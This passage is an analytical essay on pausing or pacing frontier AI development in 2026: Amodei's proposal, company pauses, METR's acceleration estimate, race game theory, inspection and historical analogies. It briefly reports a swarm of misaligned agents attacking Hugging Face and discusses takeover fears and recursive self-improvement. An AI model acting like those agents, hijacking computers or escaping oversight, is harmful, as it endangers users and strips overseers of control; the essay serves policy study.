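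Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that he had seen from the attack on Hugging Face what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

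The plan assumes that developers can learn to build very capable AI safely if they get more time, perhaps "an extra year or two". If they can't, the extra time only postpones the disaster. The ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose could lead to many deaths by delaying cures if they are wrong about the danger. Amodei mentions his own father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

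In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi reads the worry about authoritarian states as a worry about a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. That is a fair request, because the answer would show whether the two sides disagree mainly about diplomacy or about the danger itself.

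### Promises and pauses up to December 2026

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, but President Trump did not. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports his remark that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

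On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready and is moving more than 100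 additional technical staff to work such as safety. Neither company stopped releasing frontier models. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

On 30 November both companies asked for limits that would also apply to their rivals. Amodei wants a law that lets authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses unacceptable risks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but leaves open how to enforce them. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats, whose leaders want an AI bill, take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Congress may then become more willing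 to act, though the White House may still oppose a bill.

### Acting before the effects are known

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty with all such rules in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could easily have kept cars off most of its streets, but hardly anyone foresaw smog or suburbs full of commuters. By 1970 people knew about the smog, but millions of them could not get to work without a car.

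A ban on superintelligence would take effect before there is anything to dismantle. Its supporters have to rely on argument and on evidence from weaker systems, because nobody has seen a superintelligence. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause came too soon, because the models of the time could not act as agents and there was little to learn from studying them. He now wants to lengthen the period in which people can see the problems and still fix them easily.

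AI that helps to build AI shortens that period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the best outside evidence of how much. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

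These numbers are uncertain. The measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company as much.

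Even so, doubling the pace of AI progress would matter a great deal to a legislature. At the old pace, the first clear warning of some danger might come two years before AI can cause it, which leaves time to pass a law that takes 18 months. At twice the pace, the warning would come only one year ahead, and the law would pass six months too late.

| Pace of progress | Time from warning to danger | When the law arrives |
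|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 24 months | 6 months early |
| 1.3 times as fast | 18.5 months | About two weeks early |
| Twice as fast | 12 months | 6 months late |
| Three times as fast | 8 months | 10 months late |

Short delays recover little of the time lost to faster development. If a company working at double speed stopped all progress for six weeks, it would still make 1.77 years' worth of progress that year, measured at the old rate. Anthropic's delay slows its progress less than a full stop would, because smaller research projects are continuing.

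In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reacted strongly to METR's estimate. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, in 2027 a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They wrote in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The forecast also depends heavily on one estimate for one company.

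Amodei's most specific remedy would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and would let a regulator extend the wait. If every generation needed the previous one's help from the start, a 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four generations a year, however fast the models worked. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. Two weeks may be enough for researchers to find an obvious fault in a new model, but a wait that short would hardly slow a company that takes months to train one.

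Amodei calls this a limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself and builds its successors without people. The term will need a careful legal definition. Two researchers complained in a July note published by METR (2026) that people use it in very different senses.

### The race as a game

Competition can undo a pause that every developer wants. Two developers, A and B, each choose between pausing and racing, with these results:

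| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both paused. Ellul might have seen this as technique following its own logic, but a rule that changed the payoffs would change the result.

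If an inspector catches a racing developer with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *F*, racing alone is worth 4 − *dF*, so pausing is better when *dF* is greater than 1. The same condition applies when the other developer races, since racing gains 1 in that case too. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 2. With a 10% chance, it has to exceed 10, which is more than the developer could have won by racing. A larger prize also requires a larger penalty. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, *dF* would have to exceed 7 to keep a developer from breaking a pause.

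Fear of the technology can partly replace an inspector. Suppose there is a 2% chance that racing ends in a disaster worth −100 to both developers. Racing alone is then worth 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 100, or 1.92, so a developer whose rival pauses will pause too, even without an inspector. But if it expects its rival to race, and thinks a disaster is no more likely with two racers than with one, it will race too, because pausing is worth −2 and racing about −1. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rival will readily accept that assumption.

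Each developer's beliefs about the other therefore matter as much as its beliefs about AI. OpenAI cited its September pause as an example of a choice it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards.

Repeated dealings also help. If each developer threatens to race forever once the other has raced, a developer that breaks the pause gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Pausing is then the better choice even without a penalty, if the chance of another round is above one third. But the threat fails if a developer can race in secret, or if it wins so much in one round that its rival can no longer punish it. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" implies that the race has such a decisive round.

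### What inspectors would have to see

To enforce a pause, inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and whether anyone is using them to train a larger model. They would also need to know what a new model can do before its release, and whether it is already helping to build its successor. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but it is much harder to see how researchers use a model inside a company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident Anthropic's acceleration was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training. An inspector who tracked only that computing power could have missed the acceleration.

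Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

METR's November assessment, which was separate from that scheme, ran into a similar problem. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, explained in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration could show others how to go faster. He has a point, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted evidence would have been dangerous to publish. Inspectors who reported in confidence to a government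 could see more, but the public would then have to trust both the inspectors and the government.

Inspectors would also need an agreed measure of capability. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models split text differently. If one model predicts a whole word with probability 1/16, it scores 16 on that word. A model that predicts the same word as two halves, each with probability 1/4, scores 4, though its prediction is no better. Perplexity also doesn't measure gains from letting a model reason step by step, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores, which come from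 its internal code.

According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A company that sets its own threshold also decides when it has crossed it. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

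Faster progress also makes cheating harder to catch. If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project, they will find 72% of projects that take a year but only 47% of those that take six months. In the race game, the penalty needed to protect a pause would rise from about 1.4 to about 2.1.

### A pause that held and a treaty that failed

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers to put off certain experiments joining genes from different organisms. No law required this, but laboratories appear to have complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

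The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was legally binding, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

The voluntary pause held and the binding treaty failed, which fits the race game fairly well. A biologist who broke the pause could not publish her results without revealing the breach, and she only had to wait some months for permission. The Soviet army expected a lasting advantage from work that nobody could see. AI resembles the biologists' case in that few organisations can train a frontier model today. But those organisations have far more to gain from breaking a pause than Berg's colleagues had, and they can use a new model for months without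 publishing anything.

### Limiting access and knowledge instead

Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that governments should worry less about how intelligent AI becomes. He describes an agent's impact by the formula IKC + KC + C. I stands for intelligence, K for usable knowledge and C for control, meaning the actions the agent can carry out with its permissions and tools. Each runs from 0 to 1. An agent with an intelligence of 1 but only 0.1 for knowledge and control scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.1, or 0.12. Halving its intelligence reduces this to 0.115, while halving its control reduces it to 0.06.

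The result is less impressive than it looks, because Luuk chose a formula in which control multiplies every term. His argument about experiments is better. A brilliant scientist may choose better experiments than her colleagues, but a six-month drug trial still takes her six months. In his model, an agent picks the best experiment some of the time and otherwise picks at random. If one experiment in ten is useful, an agent that picks the best one 90% of the time succeeds on 91% of its tries, and an agent that picks it 10% of the time succeeds on 19%. The better agent is 4.8 times as fast, and would never be more than nine times as fast, however rare useful experiments became.

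Compulsory approvals further reduce a cleverer agent's advantage, since it has to wait for them as long as a stupid one. In Luuk's simulations of digital work, they cut the cleverer agent's lead from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. He recommends giving agents few permissions, keeping dangerous knowledge from them and requiring physical steps, such as a person turning a key, before critical actions.

Luuk concedes that these brakes are weaker in purely digital work, where a test may take a fraction of a second. That is a large exception, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked entirely with software. He also says that commercial pressure works against narrow permissions and slow approvals, and his simulations leave out competitive races.

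He argues against limiting an AI's intelligence because no operator can reduce it in time if the AI improves itself quickly, and limits on access have time to work if it improves slowly. This is a good argument against trying to weaken a running system, but not against a ban, which applies before anyone has built the system. However, his warning that somebody else may build the stronger system is an argument against a ban that covers only some countries.

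A government that doesn't know whether a ban or access limits are more likely to fail has good reason to want both. Somebody could build in secret despite the ban, and a system could find a way around the limits.

### Who gains power from a ban

Whoever enforces a ban gains power. An authority that can inspect every large data centre and decide who may train a model could favour its friends or spy on its critics. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that risk because they think the alternative is extinction, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may reasonably refuse.

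Slowing down could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. He quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. The charge suits the Chinese government, but it has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep American export controls.

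The costs of regulation can have a similar effect inside one country. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and a company with $100 million would spend half. Amodei would apply his rules only to developers at or near the frontier, so small companies would be exempt until they became good enough to compete. The leaders would have the most reason to want them gone at that point.

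But an unrestrained race can concentrate power as well. If the winner's lead is decisive, a single company or government will hold a machine that nobody else can match. A ban that bound everyone, including the governments enforcing it, would at least leave no one with a superintelligence to rule with. It would be far more dangerous to exempt state laboratories, and governments that think their security depends on AI will be tempted to ask for that exemption.
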